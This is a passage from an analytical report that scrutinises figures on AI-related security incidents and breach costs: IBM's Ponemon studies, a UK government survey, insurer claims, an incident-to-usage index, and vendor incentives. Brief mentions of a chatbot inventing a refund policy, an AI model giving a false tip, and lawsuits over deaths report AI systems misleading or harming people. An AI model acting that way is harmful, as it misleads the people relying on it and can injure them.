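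They conclude that models of this kind are inadequate for judging risk on their own. They want panels of experts to decide which phase a type of incident is in, using the statistics as one input. To show how this might work, they read the self-driving reports and picked out three turning points in California: the first incident involving the operator Waymo in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023. This is a sensible reading of the industry's growth, but no independent panel took part, and all three events mark changes in exposure, which do not show whether each mile became safer.

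### Incidents compared with usage

Road safety can be measured simply, in deaths per mile driven. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to build a similar measure for the most advanced AI models. The report argues for a larger AI insurance market, and its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

The paper averages four series into an index of incidents and five into an index of usage. Each series starts at 1 in 2023 where data exist. The paper acknowledges that every series has faults.

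| Index | Series | Main faults |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database | Publicity adds reports, while growing familiarity with AI reduces them |
| Incidents | OpenAI's content removals, notices from users and child-safety reports | More spending on detection reveals more violations; includes harm prevented |
| Incidents | Anthropic's account bans and child-safety reports | As for OpenAI, with no usable 2023 baseline |
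| Incidents | Lawsuits over generative AI | Depends on the legal market; mostly American |
| Usage | Monthly users of Google's Gemini and weekly users of ChatGPT (two series) | Measures how many people use AI, not how much; misses most business use |
| Usage | Daily ChatGPT messages | No 2023 data |
| Usage | Tokens, the small units of text that models process | Reasoning models use far more per task; Google runs AI on every search |
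| Usage | Business spending on access to models, with double weight | Misses companies' in-house models; takes no account of falling prices |

By 2025, the incident index had risen to 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index to 19.3 times, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80 per cent.

Trout and colleagues repeated the calculation leaving out each series in turn, and then each possible pair. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. With one series left out, it ended at between 11 and 31 per cent of its 2023 level. It rose sharply only when they removed both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, which left just what OpenAI and Anthropic disclose about themselves. The rise was partly because those disclosures include so little data for 2023.

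These checks show that the fall does not depend on any one series, but they cannot detect a fault that several series share. Incident databases and lawsuits both rely on people noticing a problem and then reporting it or suing. There is no reason to expect reports and lawsuits to grow 19-fold just because usage has. If the probability of recording an incident fell from 10 to 2 per cent, the ratio would drop by 80 per cent even if AI were no safer. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting in the AI Incident Database is growing, and that it far outweighs the effect of publicity.

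The companies' disclosures probably overstate growth in incidents, since better detection and blocked attempts both add to the incident index. This may explain part of the contrast between two narrower comparisons in the same appendix. Cases in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled from 2023 to 2025 while business spending on models grew 25-fold, so the ratio of cases to spending fell by 91 per cent. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only about 12 per cent. The main index fell by an average of 56 per cent a year. Incidents appear to be growing more slowly than usage, but the size of the gap depends on which data are used.

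Most of the incidents also involve consumers, whereas the insurers are mainly concerned with businesses that run AI agents. The ratio gives a trivial incident the same weight as a disaster. The same report warns that the worst cases are becoming more serious, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Total losses could rise even if incidents per unit of usage kept falling.

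Trout and colleagues present the ratio as support for the claim that AI and its guardrails are improving with use. Even a perfectly measured fall would not show that security controls had caused it. Developers may have made their models more accurate, users may have learned which tasks not to give them, or the mix of tasks may have changed. For example, people might run a million risky agent tasks in one year and have 100 incidents. The next year they might run the same million tasks, again with 100 incidents, and add nine million simple requests for summaries with 18 incidents. The overall rate would fall by 88 per cent, from 100 to 11.8 per million, although the risky tasks were as dangerous as before and nobody had added a control.

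The index also does not record which organisations used which controls. It cannot show whether those with stronger protection improved faster than the rest, which is the comparison a buyer would need.

### IBM's year-on-year rises

IBM's annual study of data breaches is a common source for claims that AI incidents are increasing. The *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (IBM, 2025) covers breaches at 600 organisations between March 2024 and February 2025, and IBM (2026) announced results from a similar number for the following 12 months. *Policy without control* (ComplexDiscovery, 2026) explains that each study draws a new, non-random sample of organisations and matches it to earlier samples on characteristics, so the two sets of results do not track the same companies over time.

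| Measure | 2025 report | 2026 report | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breached organisations with an incident involving their AI models or applications | 13% (another 8% unsure) | 21% | 62% |
| Breached organisations with an incident involving shadow AI | 20% (another 11% unsure) | 43% | 115% |
| Breaches in which attackers used AI | 16% of breaches | About 25% of malicious breaches | 56%, if the two shares are comparable |

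The increases of 8 and 23 percentage points in the first two rows are too large for chance alone to explain. If the samples were random, the margin of error on each change would be four or five points. But the increases may still reflect differences in which companies took part, how much AI they used and how well they recognised incidents.

Better recognition of incidents could explain much of the reported rise in incidents involving companies' own AI. In the 2025 report, 13 per cent of organisations said they had had such an incident and 8 per cent were unsure. If every unsure organisation had had one, the 2025 figure would also have been 21 per cent. That is an extreme assumption, but even a partial improvement in companies' knowledge of their AI systems would have raised the reported share.

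Growth in use could have the same effect, because the percentages are not adjusted for how much AI each organisation ran. If 40 per cent of the first sample and 65 per cent of the second had AI applications that an attacker could reach, then about a third of the organisations with such applications would have had an incident in each year. Wider adoption would then explain the whole rise from 13 to 21 per cent.

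The increase in shadow AI incidents is harder to attribute to better recognition. Counting every unsure answer in 2025 as an incident would raise that year's figure only to 31 per cent, well below the later 43 per cent. Companies do not seem to have been looking harder either, since ComplexDiscovery reports that regular audits for unapproved AI became less common, falling from 34 to 29 per cent. Such incidents probably became more widespread among the organisations studied. This does not show that each use of an unapproved tool became riskier, because staff may have used such tools more.

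Press coverage can also change the meaning of the figure. The 43 per cent is the share of breached organisations that had at least one security incident involving shadow AI, but the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive described it as the share of security incidents that involved shadow AI.

The claim about attackers' use of AI has the weakest basis of the three. IBM's 56 per cent increase matches a rise from 16 to 25 per cent, but IBM describes the 16 per cent as a share of all data breaches and the 25 per cent as a share of malicious ones. In the 2025 report, IBM also attributes only 51 per cent of breaches to malicious attacks, and the rest to human error and IT failures. If both 2025 figures are right, attackers used AI in about 31 per cent of malicious breaches that year, and 25 per cent in 2026 would be a fall. If the 16 per cent was already a share of malicious breaches and IBM described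 it loosely, the rise stands. In the 2026 study, another 11 per cent of the organisations that had suffered a malicious attack could not tell whether AI was involved, which is more than the nine-point difference between the years.

IBM has also presented the change as growth in the number of attacks. Its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) lists a 56 per cent increase in AI-driven attacks among its main findings, and an IBM commentary repeats the claim. But the study compares shares of breaches, and the AI-enabled share can rise even when the number of AI-enabled breaches falls. For example, if AI-enabled breaches fell from 16 to 15 while all breaches fell from 100 to 60, the share would rise from 16 to 25 per cent.

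## What an incident costs

IBM's 2026 study puts the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million. DSIT's survey finds that the typical British business lost nothing in its most disruptive breach or attack. These figures can both be right because they cover different events and summarise them differently.

### The four categories of cost

IBM divides the cost of a breach into four categories. The amounts below are averages from its 2025 report, where the total was $4.44 million.

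| Category | What it covers | Average | Response cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and escalation | Forensic work, audits, crisis management, briefings for executives and boards | $1.47 million | Yes |
| Notification | Contacting the people affected, dealing with regulators, hiring outside experts | $0.39 million | Yes |
| Post-breach response | Help desks, credit monitoring, new accounts or cards, legal fees, discounts, fines | $1.20 million | Mostly |
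| Lost business | Downtime, lost customers, the cost of winning new ones, damage to reputation | $1.38 million | No |

The first three categories add up to $3.06 million, or 69 per cent of the total. This slightly overstates the response cost because it includes discounts, which are closer to lost business, and fines, which don't pay for any repair. In 2026, detection, escalation and lost business together made up about $3.18 million of the $4.99 million total, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). If the split between lost business and the other two was the same as in 2025, all costs other than lost business again came to about 69 per cent of the total.

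IBM's four cost categories do not include stolen money or harm to the people whose data leaked. The cryptocurrency stolen from Binance would not count, although the investigation and any lost customers would.

An AI incident can also create work that doesn't fit these categories well. Investigators can usually work out which records were in a copied customer database, but if a chatbot has revealed private data to some of its users, they may have to search every conversation. Companies with the patchy agent records that EMA's survey found would struggle to do this.

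Cutting off an agent is usually quicker, but work that depends on the agent stops until someone issues new credentials. A company without a tested procedure may also lose time, as Binance did when it had to build one during the theft.

Sometimes the model itself needs repair. After the false tip in Philadelphia, Anthropic said it was modifying its training, a kind of work that IBM's list of activities doesn't cover. Withdrawing a model in the meantime would count as lost business if customers relied on it. According to OODA Loop, IBM's researchers wrote that attacks on a model's behaviour extend the clean-up "beyond technical recovery into trust and governance". Nobody appears to have published a separate cost for any of these tasks.

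### Mean, median and percentile

Suppose ten companies each have an incident. Six lose nothing, three lose £1,000 each and one loses £997,000. The mean loss (the total divided by the number of companies) is £100,000. The median loss (the middle value when the companies are ranked by loss) is £0. Without the company that lost £997,000, the mean would drop to about £333 and the median would still be £0.

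A percentile marks another point in the same ranking. If the 95th percentile is £4,000, 95 per cent of companies lost £4,000 or less. The other 5 per cent might have lost £5,000 or £50 million.

A firm that wants to know what a typical incident costs needs the median, while an insurer needs the mean, because the mean multiplied by the number of incidents gives their total cost. Multiplying a median of £0 by the number of incidents gives a total of £0, which is wrong if even one company lost money.

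### IBM's mean and the UK's median

In DSIT's survey, 952 businesses that had identified a breach or attack estimated the cost of their most disruptive one. The median was £0, three-quarters put the cost at £200 or less, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. IBM's mean was $4.99 million, or about £3.75 million using the conversion in Infosecurity Magazine's *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million* (2026), which is more than 900 times the 95th percentile in DSIT's survey. IBM's average for British organisations alone was $4.14 million in 2025, so nationality does not explain the gap.

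Most of the gap comes from which incidents each study includes. In the UK survey, a phishing email that nobody acted on can be a business's most disruptive attack of the year. Phishing was the most disruptive type of attack for 69 per cent of the businesses affected, and 72 per cent needed no time to recover. IBM includes only breaches that put confidential records at risk, and it leaves out very small and very large ones. The breaches in its 2025 report ranged from 2,960 to 113,620 records.

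Few of the British cases were breaches of that kind. Among businesses that had identified a breach or attack, 2 per cent said that someone had altered, destroyed or taken personal data, and 2 per cent said the same of organisational data. Together these are at most 4 per cent of the businesses, so all of them could have lost more than the 95th percentile. The match is rough, because IBM's definition also includes cases where records were only potentially at risk.

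The organisations also differ in size. Most British businesses have fewer than ten employees, whereas IBM's researchers interviewed an average of nearly six people at each organisation in 2025, more than many small firms employ. In DSIT's data, costs rise with the severity of the incident and the size of the business. The 90th percentile cost was £1,500 for all businesses with a breach or attack, £10,000 for those that suffered an outcome such as lost data or money, and £83,600 for medium and large businesses with such an outcome. The last figure comes from only 47 businesses, so it depends on the answers of about five.

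The two studies' results can both be right if a small share of businesses have very expensive breaches. About 612,000 UK businesses identified a breach or attack. If one in 1,000 of them had a breach that cost £3.75 million, those 612 breaches would cost about £2.3 billion in total. They would add £3,750 to the mean cost per affected business but leave the median at £0 and the 95th percentile at £4,000.

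A survey of 952 businesses would include about one of those cases on average. Including one would raise the survey's mean by roughly £3,900, while a sample with none would leave out the £2.3 billion entirely. DSIT stopped publishing means this year for this reason, and because a mean dominated by a few companies could reveal their losses.

Both studies rely on people's estimates, and the British ones may be too low. In DSIT's interviews, most organisations did not prioritise tracking the cost of cyber incidents, so some answers of £0 probably leave out staff time.

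Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* covers claims from the cyber insurer's mid-size to large clients, whose annual revenue averages $2.04 billion. In the first half of 2026, only 3.4 per cent of claims had an incurred loss, so the median claim, like the median British breach, cost nothing. The claims with a loss averaged about $470,000. Extortion accounted for 5.8 per cent of claims but 73 per cent of losses.

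Resilience's average loss is less than a tenth of IBM's $4.99 million, although Resilience's clients are large. Its average will rise as recent claims mature. It may also leave out costs that clients pay themselves before the insurance starts, and policies rarely cover lasting damage to reputation, which IBM includes. But Resilience's highest average for any half-year since the start of 2024 was $907,000, still less than a fifth of IBM's figure. A large company that budgets $4.99 million for its next incident is almost certainly planning for one much worse than usual.

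### Figures for AI incidents

The best-known cost figures for AI incidents come from three companies that sell related services. IBM's figures cover data breaches. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) asked 975 senior executives in 21 countries about losses from all kinds of AI risk. The Infosys Knowledge Institute, the research arm of an IT services company, surveyed 1,502 senior executives in North America, western Europe, Australia and New Zealand for *Responsible enterprise AI in the agentic era* (2025).

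| Source | Average | What it measures | Security losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | $6.07 million | One breach involving model inversion | Yes |
| IBM | $5.89 million | One breach involving prompt injection | Yes |
| EY | $4.4 million | One company's losses from AI risks | Mixed with many others |
| Infosys Knowledge Institute | $800,000 | One company's losses from AI incidents over two years | Excludes security and data breaches |

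In a model inversion attack, someone studies a model's answers to infer or reconstruct its training data. A hospital's model might reveal details from patients' records to an attacker who never gained access to the records. IBM's average covers the whole breach, including any part unrelated to the model.

The two IBM averages are probably based on few cases. About 126 of the 602 organisations (21 per cent) had a breach involving their AI models or applications. In 2025, 24 per cent of such organisations reported model inversion and 17 per cent reported prompt injection. If the shares were similar in 2026, the averages come from about 30 and 21 organisations. In a group of 21 where the other breaches cost $5 million each, one $24 million breach would raise the average to $5.9 million.

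IBM also singled out these two types because they were the most expensive. When a study compares several small groups, the highest averages are probably partly due to chance. A year earlier, breaches involving AI models cost an average of $4.46 million, almost the same as the $4.44 million for all breaches. The 2026 figures are therefore weak evidence that an attack on an AI system costs more than other breaches.

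The 2026 study also gives costs for two other kinds of breach. Breaches involving shadow AI averaged $5.39 million, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). IBM's $6 million figure for "AI-enabled" breaches covers attacks made with AI, mostly deepfake impersonation and malware, whether or not the victim had an AI system.

EY's figure of $4.4 million is much broader, covering a company's total loss from AI risks. In EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, the most common problems were breaking AI regulations (57 per cent of companies), harm to sustainability goals (55 per cent) and biased outputs (53 per cent), all of which can occur without a security incident. Nearly every company reported a loss, and 64 per cent had lost more than $1 million. Multiplying the $4.4 million by the likelihood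 of a cyberattack would make no sense, because the figure includes losses that no security control could prevent.

EY (2025) surveyed companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue and found an average loss of $3.9 million among its 100 British respondents. This is consistent with DSIT's median of £0, because very few British businesses are that large and EY's figure is not the cost of a single breach.

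Infosys's $800,000 figure is also a poor estimate of security losses because it excludes the costs of privacy, security and data breaches. It covers lost revenue and higher costs from AI that had unintended consequences, but not legal fines or damage to reputation. Breach costs were left out even though 27 per cent of the survey's respondents had experienced a security breach involving AI and 33 per cent a privacy violation.

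The survey shows how much an average can depend on a few large losses. Respondents chose from bands, and 8 per cent picked the highest, "more than $2 million". Taking the midpoint of each lower band and assuming $3 million for the top one gives an average of about $810,000, close to the published figure. Assuming $10 million for the top band would raise the average to about $1.4 million but leave the median a little above $500,000.

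Insurance records do not yet support the multimillion-dollar figures. Resilience found no losses in the first half of 2026 from prompt injection, exploitation of models or misuse of AI agents. This may partly reflect how insurers classify claims. In IBM's 2026 study, the two most common causes of breaches of AI systems were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins and badly configured cloud services, at 27 per cent each. An insurer might record either as an ordinary software or supplier failure.

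### Why cost per incident misleads

An accurate average cost per incident can still mislead someone judging whether a control works. Suppose a group of companies has 100 incidents a year, of which 90 cost $10,000 each and 10 cost $1 million each. One control would stop 80 of the small incidents, saving $800,000 a year, while another would stop one large incident and save $1 million.

| | No control | Stops 80 small incidents | Stops one large incident |
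|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 20 | 99 |
| Total cost | $10.9 million | $10.1 million | $9.9 million |
| Mean cost per incident | $109,000 | $505,000 | $100,000 |
| Change in total cost | – | Down 7% | Down 9% |

The mean cost per incident and the number of incidents are equally poor guides to how much money is saved. Stopping the 80 small incidents saves the companies $800,000, but the mean cost becomes almost five times as high. The number of incidents falls by 80 per cent, while the total cost falls by only 7 per cent. Stopping one large incident saves more money than stopping all 80 small ones, but hardly changes the number of incidents.

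The same effect could explain part of the 12 per cent rise in IBM's average between 2025 and 2026. If companies prevented more of the cheaper breaches, the average cost of the rest would rise even if no breach had become more expensive.

A better measure is expected annual loss, which is the average number of incidents per year multiplied by their average cost. If incidents vary widely, the analyst can calculate it for each type and add the results. In the example of 100 companies, the expected annual loss per company is $109,000 without a control, $101,000 with the control that stops small incidents and $99,000 with the one that stops a large incident. A company that only wants to save money should therefore pay no more than about $8,000 a year for the first control or $10,000 for the second.

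The same method converts IBM's figure of $5.89 million per prompt injection breach into an expected annual loss. Suppose one organisation in ten has a data breach each year, 21 per cent of those breaches involve its AI, and 17 per cent of those involve prompt injection. The chance of a prompt injection breach is then about 0.36 per cent a year. The expected annual loss is about $21,000, and a defence that halved the risk would save about $10,500 a year. This estimate depends as much on the assumed breach rate as on the cost per breach, and a company that relies heavily on AI agents may face a far higher risk.

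Insurers' data allow a similar calculation with real losses. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, claims at Resilience rose from 33.7 to 45.9 per 100 policies, while the share of claims with a loss fell from 7.3 to 3.4 per cent and the average loss fell from $784,000 to $470,000. Multiplying the three numbers for each period gives a loss per policy of about $19,300 in the first half of 2025 and $7,300 a year later, a fall of about 60 per cent despite the rise in claims. The fall will shrink as the 2026 claims mature.

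Random variation in the number of large incidents can easily hide a change in expected annual loss. If the companies in the example average ten large incidents a year and these occur independently, seven in one year and thirteen in the next would not be unusual. Three more or fewer than average would change the total loss by $3 million, nearly four times what the companies save by stopping 80 small incidents.

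Expected annual loss is also the same for a certain loss of $10,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 million. A company that could not survive the larger loss may sensibly pay more for a control that prevents it than the control is expected to save.

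## How vendors produce their figures

The $4.99 million average comes from an annual study that IBM commissions from the Ponemon Institute, a company that researches privacy and data security. Ponemon recruits organisations and interviews their staff. IBM, which sells security software and services, analyses and publishes the results. Law firms, trade magazines and other security companies then repeat the findings, often alongside advice to buy products or services. Errors can enter at each stage, and readers can catch some of them with simple arithmetic.

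### From interviews to an average

Ponemon studies only organisations that have already had a breach, so its data can show what a breach costs but not how likely one is. It does not pick the organisations at random. In the 2025 edition, IBM calls the choice of whom to approach "judgmental" and believes it favours organisations with mature privacy or security programmes. Such organisations may contain breaches more cheaply than others, or they may find and record more of the costs, so it is unclear whether the average is too high or too low.

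For that edition, the researchers held 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations with people who knew about their organisation's breach, including chief executives, finance heads and IT staff. They recorded nothing that would identify an organisation. This probably made people more willing to talk, but nobody outside the study can check their answers against a company's accounts.

The interviewees mark each category of cost on a number line instead of stating an exact amount, which IBM says protects confidentiality and persuades more organisations to answer. They then give a separate estimate of indirect and opportunity costs. On a line from zero to $5 million, placing a mark too far right by 2 per cent of the line's length adds $100,000. Across 600 organisations, such errors largely cancel out if people guess too high as often as too low, but not if most of them err in the same direction.

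IBM's study uses activity-based costing, which lists the tasks that a breach caused and assigns each a cost based on the resources it used. If five employees each spend 60 hours on an investigation and their time costs $100 an hour, the investigation costs $30,000, even though the company never receives a bill. The cost of lost customers is harder to estimate, and IBM acknowledges that it extrapolates their value. A company with 100,000 customers worth $300 each might attribute the loss of 2 per cent of them to the breach, at a cost of $600,000. If half of those customers would have left anyway, the breach cost the company $300,000 in lost customers.

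IBM's exclusion of very small and very large breaches also affects the average. The 2026 edition covers breaches of 2,590 to 115,380 records, nearly the same range as the year before, according to Paubox's *Healthcare tops breach costs for 13th consecutive year* (2026). Paubox, which sells email security, says that breaches of millions of records would distort the average, and advises readers to treat the figures as typical. But leaving out the smallest breaches raises the average, and most breaches may be small.

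The upper limit also removes the events that affect the most people. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) counts 1,969 breaches in notices that US authorities published in the first half of the year. One breach, at the learning platform Canvas, accounted for about 275 million of the at least 343 million people affected. IBM warns against applying its cost per record to such large breaches. Its 2025 average of $160 per customer record would put the cost of the Canvas breach at $44 billion.

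Because Ponemon recruits a new sample each year, averages for small groups can change a lot even when the risk has not. Healthcare organisations made up 2 per cent of the 2025 sample, or about 12 organisations. The industry's average breach cost fell from $7.42 million in 2025 to $6.64 million in 2026. If the 2026 sample also included 12 healthcare organisations, one breach that cost $9.4 million less would explain the whole fall. Regional averages are only slightly more reliable. IBM (2026) bases its figure for Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg on 34 organisations.

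### The limits that IBM states

The 2025 edition ends with a list of limitations. Ponemon again used structured interviews, activity-based costing and a new matched sample for the 2026 edition. SecureWorld and Baker Donelson mention none of the listed limitations in their articles on the 2026 edition.

IBM says that margins of error and confidence intervals cannot be applied to its results because the sample is nonstatistical. These measures describe how much a random sample is likely to differ from the population it represents. IBM also did not test for nonresponse bias. If companies with the most expensive breaches tended to refuse an interview, the average cost would be too low, and no one could detect this from the data. Respondents may also have given inaccurate or untruthful answers, and extrapolating costs may have introduced further errors.

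IBM says that it left variables out of its analysis and cannot tell how much of the results they would explain. This is the most serious limitation for anyone choosing security controls. IBM's 2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report compares each of 30 factors "in isolation" with the average breach cost. Twenty-one of them are associated with lower costs. Among these, the largest difference is $227,192, for DevSecOps (building security checks into software development from the start), and the smallest is $110,772, for board oversight.

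The 21 differences probably overlap, because companies with one of these controls are likely to have many of the others. Each difference would then partly reflect the other controls, or simply a larger security budget. The differences add up to about $3.77 million, or 85 per cent of that year's average breach cost of $4.44 million. If they were separate effects, a company that adopted all 21 controls could expect its next breach to cost only about $670,000.

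One factor on the list is "quantum security tools", which were associated with breach costs $196,951 below the average. These tools protect data against future quantum computers that could break today's encryption. No known attacker had such a computer in 2024 or early 2025, so the tools are very unlikely to have reduced the cost of those breaches by working as designed. Companies that bought them early probably differed from the rest in other ways that lowered their costs.

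### Checking whether figures fit together

Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026) reports that AI-related breaches in the 2026 study cost $5.33 million on average, against $4.70 million for breaches that did not involve AI. Kiteworks sells software that controls access to sensitive data. If every breach belongs to one group or the other, the overall average of $4.99 million determines how large each group must be:

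share of AI-related breaches = (4.99 − 4.70) ÷ (5.33 − 4.70) = 0.46

About 46 per cent of the breaches would have to be AI-related, but the same article puts the share at 21 per cent. Rounding could change the 46 per cent by less than two percentage points, which is too little to explain the difference.

| Average with AI | Average without AI | Share with AI | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.33 million | $4.70 million | 21% (incidents involving AI models or applications) | $4.83 million |
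| $5.33 million | $4.70 million | 46% | $4.99 million |
| $5.39 million (shadow AI) | $4.70 million | 43% (shadow AI) | $5.00 million |

Judging by the last row, one possible explanation is that $4.70 million is the average for breaches without shadow AI and someone paired it with the wrong figure. Combining the $4.70 million with the average for shadow AI breaches gives the published overall average, allowing for rounding.

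Alternatively, "AI-related" may cover breaches that involved either shadow AI or the company's own AI systems. Depending on the overlap, that group would make up 43 to 64 per cent of breaches, a range that includes 46 per cent. Organisations that were unsure whether AI was involved could also explain the gap. But if they made up 8 per cent of the sample, as in 2025, their breaches would have had to cost about $6.7 million on average.

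Neither IBM's press release nor its article on the study includes the two averages, and Kiteworks does not identify the table they come from. Only the original table and its definition of "AI-related" can settle the question. If the 21 per cent and the $5.33 million are both right, the other breaches averaged $4.90 million, and an AI-related breach costs an extra $430,000, rather than $630,000.

Even if the two averages were correct, they would not support Kiteworks' conclusion that missing governance, rather than AI itself, is the main reason for higher costs, because the averages are for breaches that involved AI and breaches that did not. Testing the conclusion would require comparing AI-related breaches at organisations with good governance to those at organisations without it.

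Similar checks reveal problems in IBM's own figures. IBM says its average breach cost of $4.99 million equals $1,100 an hour. But organisations took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, which makes the cost about $840 an hour. IBM may have divided by only the 183 days they took to identify it, which gives $1,136 an hour.

Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) quotes increases in average cost of 18 per cent for Germany and 22 per cent for South Africa from IBM's report, and gives 11 per cent for the United States. The dollar averages in the report's two editions rose by 22, 28 and 13 per cent respectively. Dividing each rise by the new average instead of the old one gives 18, 22 and 11 per cent. Exchange rates might explain the German and South African differences, but not the American one.

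Figures that seem to conflict sometimes measure different things. IBM's 2025 report puts the added cost of shadow AI at both $200,000 and $670,000. The first is the difference between breaches involving shadow AI and the average breach, while the second is the difference between organisations that had a lot of shadow AI and those that had little or none.

A comparison can also use figures from different groups of respondents. IBM reports that 85 per cent of organisations planned to spend more on security after learning what the most advanced AI models could do, compared with 64 per cent that planned to after a breach. The first figure comes from a follow-up in May 2026, which 456 of the original 602 organisations answered. It covers only the 356 that had heard of the models, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Global Data Breach Cost Rises 12% to Almost $5 Million* (2026). Eighty-five per cent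 of 356 is about 303 organisations, or 66 per cent of those that answered the follow-up. If none of the other 100 planned to spend more, the gap would shrink from 21 percentage points to two.

### How a finding changes in the retelling

Vendors sometimes describe correlations as causes. In its 2025 edition, IBM wrote that AI and automation in security "continue to drive down breach costs", but called the relationship a "correlation" in the next sentence. The $1.93 million saving in the 2026 edition comes from the same kind of correlation. Kiteworks writes in its title that governance gaps "drive" costs, and in its subtitle that the study "proves" it.

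SecureWorld draws a similarly unsupported conclusion about response speed. Breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost $5.65 million on average, and shorter ones $4.32 million. SecureWorld describes these as the same kind of breach in the same industries and attributes almost all the difference to how fast organisations responded. But in IBM's 2025 data, different kinds of breach lasted different lengths of time. Those that began with a supplier took 267 days and cost $4.91 million, while those caused by an employee's mistake took 213 days and cost $3.62 million. Some breaches probably last longer and cost more because they are harder to deal with.

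The group that a percentage describes can also change when news sites repeat it. In its global press release, IBM (2026) says that one in four malicious breaches were AI-enabled. Fierce Network, a telecoms news site, ran the release under a headline about one in four "security breaches", which would include human error and IT failures. The HIPAA Journal reported the figure as one in four organisations, although the study covers only breached ones. If about half of all breaches are malicious, as in IBM's 2025 sample, then about one in eight of all breaches was AI-enabled.

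IBM's wording varies between releases too. Readers could take the title of IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) to mean that AI carried out the attacks. The global release calls breaches "AI-enabled", which also covers a human attacker who used AI to fake a voice.

AI-enabled breaches cost an average of $6 million, which IBM describes as roughly $1 million more than the average for all breaches. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reports the $1 million as the difference from traditional malicious attacks. Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026) reports that AI-driven attacks added about $1 million, bringing the average to $4.99 million. The $1 million cannot be part of the year's increase, because the average rose by only $550,000. If one in eight breaches was AI-enabled, their extra cost raised the overall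 average by about $140,000. Even at one in four, the effect was only about $340,000.

Security Management mistook the $6 million for the new overall average. Its headline says that attackers' use of AI is helping to push the average cost of a breach to $6 million, and the article gives $4.99 million as the previous year's figure. The new average was actually $4.99 million, up from $4.44 million. The error is apparent from the article's other averages, which are $4.56 million for data stored on a company's own premises, $5.38 million for public clouds and $5.39 million for data spread across several environments. The overall average could be $6 million only if breaches of private clouds, the one missing category, cost far more than all the others.

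Smaller errors spread in the same way. The HIPAA Journal gives the average cost of a phishing breach as $5.9 million, while Kiteworks and Security Management both give $5.29 million. Agreement among many articles adds no evidence for a number, because they all depend on the same 602 organisations.

### Who gains from the figures

Security vendors benefit when a risk looks large and the type of product they sell appears to reduce it. IBM's web page for the 2026 study places the figures beside advice to control what AI agents can access and to use encryption that resists quantum computers. Its article on the study ends with links to IBM's data-security products. Paubox uses the study to recommend email filtering, although it notes that attackers most often got in through phishing by voice call or text message, which an email filter would not stop.

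Consultancies and law firms sell advice, so they benefit from findings that companies are unprepared. Baker Donelson recommends that companies regularly rehearse their incident response, and adds that it runs such exercises for clients. EY defines losses from AI risks broadly, which likewise suits a firm that advises on all of those risks.

Insurers have mixed incentives. They lose money if they underestimate risk, so they have good reason to keep accurate records for setting prices. But their public reports also help sell policies, and can draw on those records selectively. Insurers gain if customers fear a loss enough to buy cover, but they also need investors to believe the losses are manageable.

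AI developers usually benefit from low incident counts and good results in tests of their own products. They may also want credit for finding and disclosing problems. Anthropic searched transcripts and found incidents that outsiders could not have found, although it controlled the search.

| Publisher | Records it may hold | What it sells | Likely direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security seller | Customers' alerts and survey answers | Tools and monitoring | High risk, large savings from its kind of tool |
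| Consultancy or law firm | Client cases and surveys of executives | Advice | Poor preparation, broad losses |
| Insurer | Policies, claims and payments | Cover, sometimes with security services | Either way; uninsured losses missing |
| AI developer | Usage logs and test transcripts | AI models | Few or minor incidents, strong defences |

Buyers can also benefit from high cost figures. SecureWorld describes IBM's study as one that security teams "quietly use to justify next year's budget". A security manager who wants more staff has little reason to question a $4.99 million average, and a finance director may not know that the typical incident costs far less.

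These incentives do not mean that a particular figure is wrong. DevSecOps, which is mainly a way of working rather than a product, topped IBM's 2025 list of factors. It ranked well above security tools that use generative AI, and some other industry data also support measures that vendors don't sell.

### Why the data are still worth having

The companies that publish these figures often hold records that nobody else has. Random surveys find too few expensive breaches to study them well. At the rate assumed earlier, one per 1,000 affected businesses, researchers would have to survey 600,000 affected businesses to find 600 cases. Recruiting organisations known to have had an expensive breach is far more practical, although the sample is not representative.

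Privacy Rights Clearinghouse collects official notices whose main purpose is to tell people that their data may have leaked. These public records are useful for checking the number of breaches, but they are a poor source on what a company spent or which controls it had in place.

Companies can also pool their records. *2026 DBIR* (2026), the latest Data Breach Investigations Report from the telecoms company Verizon, examines more than 31,000 security incidents, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches, in 145 countries. Its appendices cover its methods and the organisations that contributed data. Using real cases avoids some of the problems of asking executives to remember and estimate, but the selection of cases still depends on who contributed.

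### Questions to ask about a figure

Before using a vendor's figure to choose a control, a reader should ask:

- Who paid for the research, and does the publisher sell the remedy that the figure supports?
- How did the researchers find the people or organisations they studied, and how many refused to take part?
- How many cases are behind this particular number, rather than behind the study as a whole?
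- What exactly counted as an incident, an AI-related breach or a cost?
- Did someone measure the amount, or did an interviewee estimate it?
- If the figure is a percentage, what is it a percentage of?
- If it is a saving or an added cost, what is the comparison group, and how else do the two groups differ?
- Do the averages for the parts combine to give the average for the whole?
- Does the original study contain the figure, with the same wording?

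## What would show that a control reduced incidents

A figure can pass all of those checks and still show only that organisations with a control had fewer incidents than organisations without it. To conclude that the control reduced incidents, a reader has to accept five premises:

1. Organisations with and without the control record incidents alike.
2. The two groups are otherwise comparable.
3. The control was in place before the incidents.
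4. The control was actually working.
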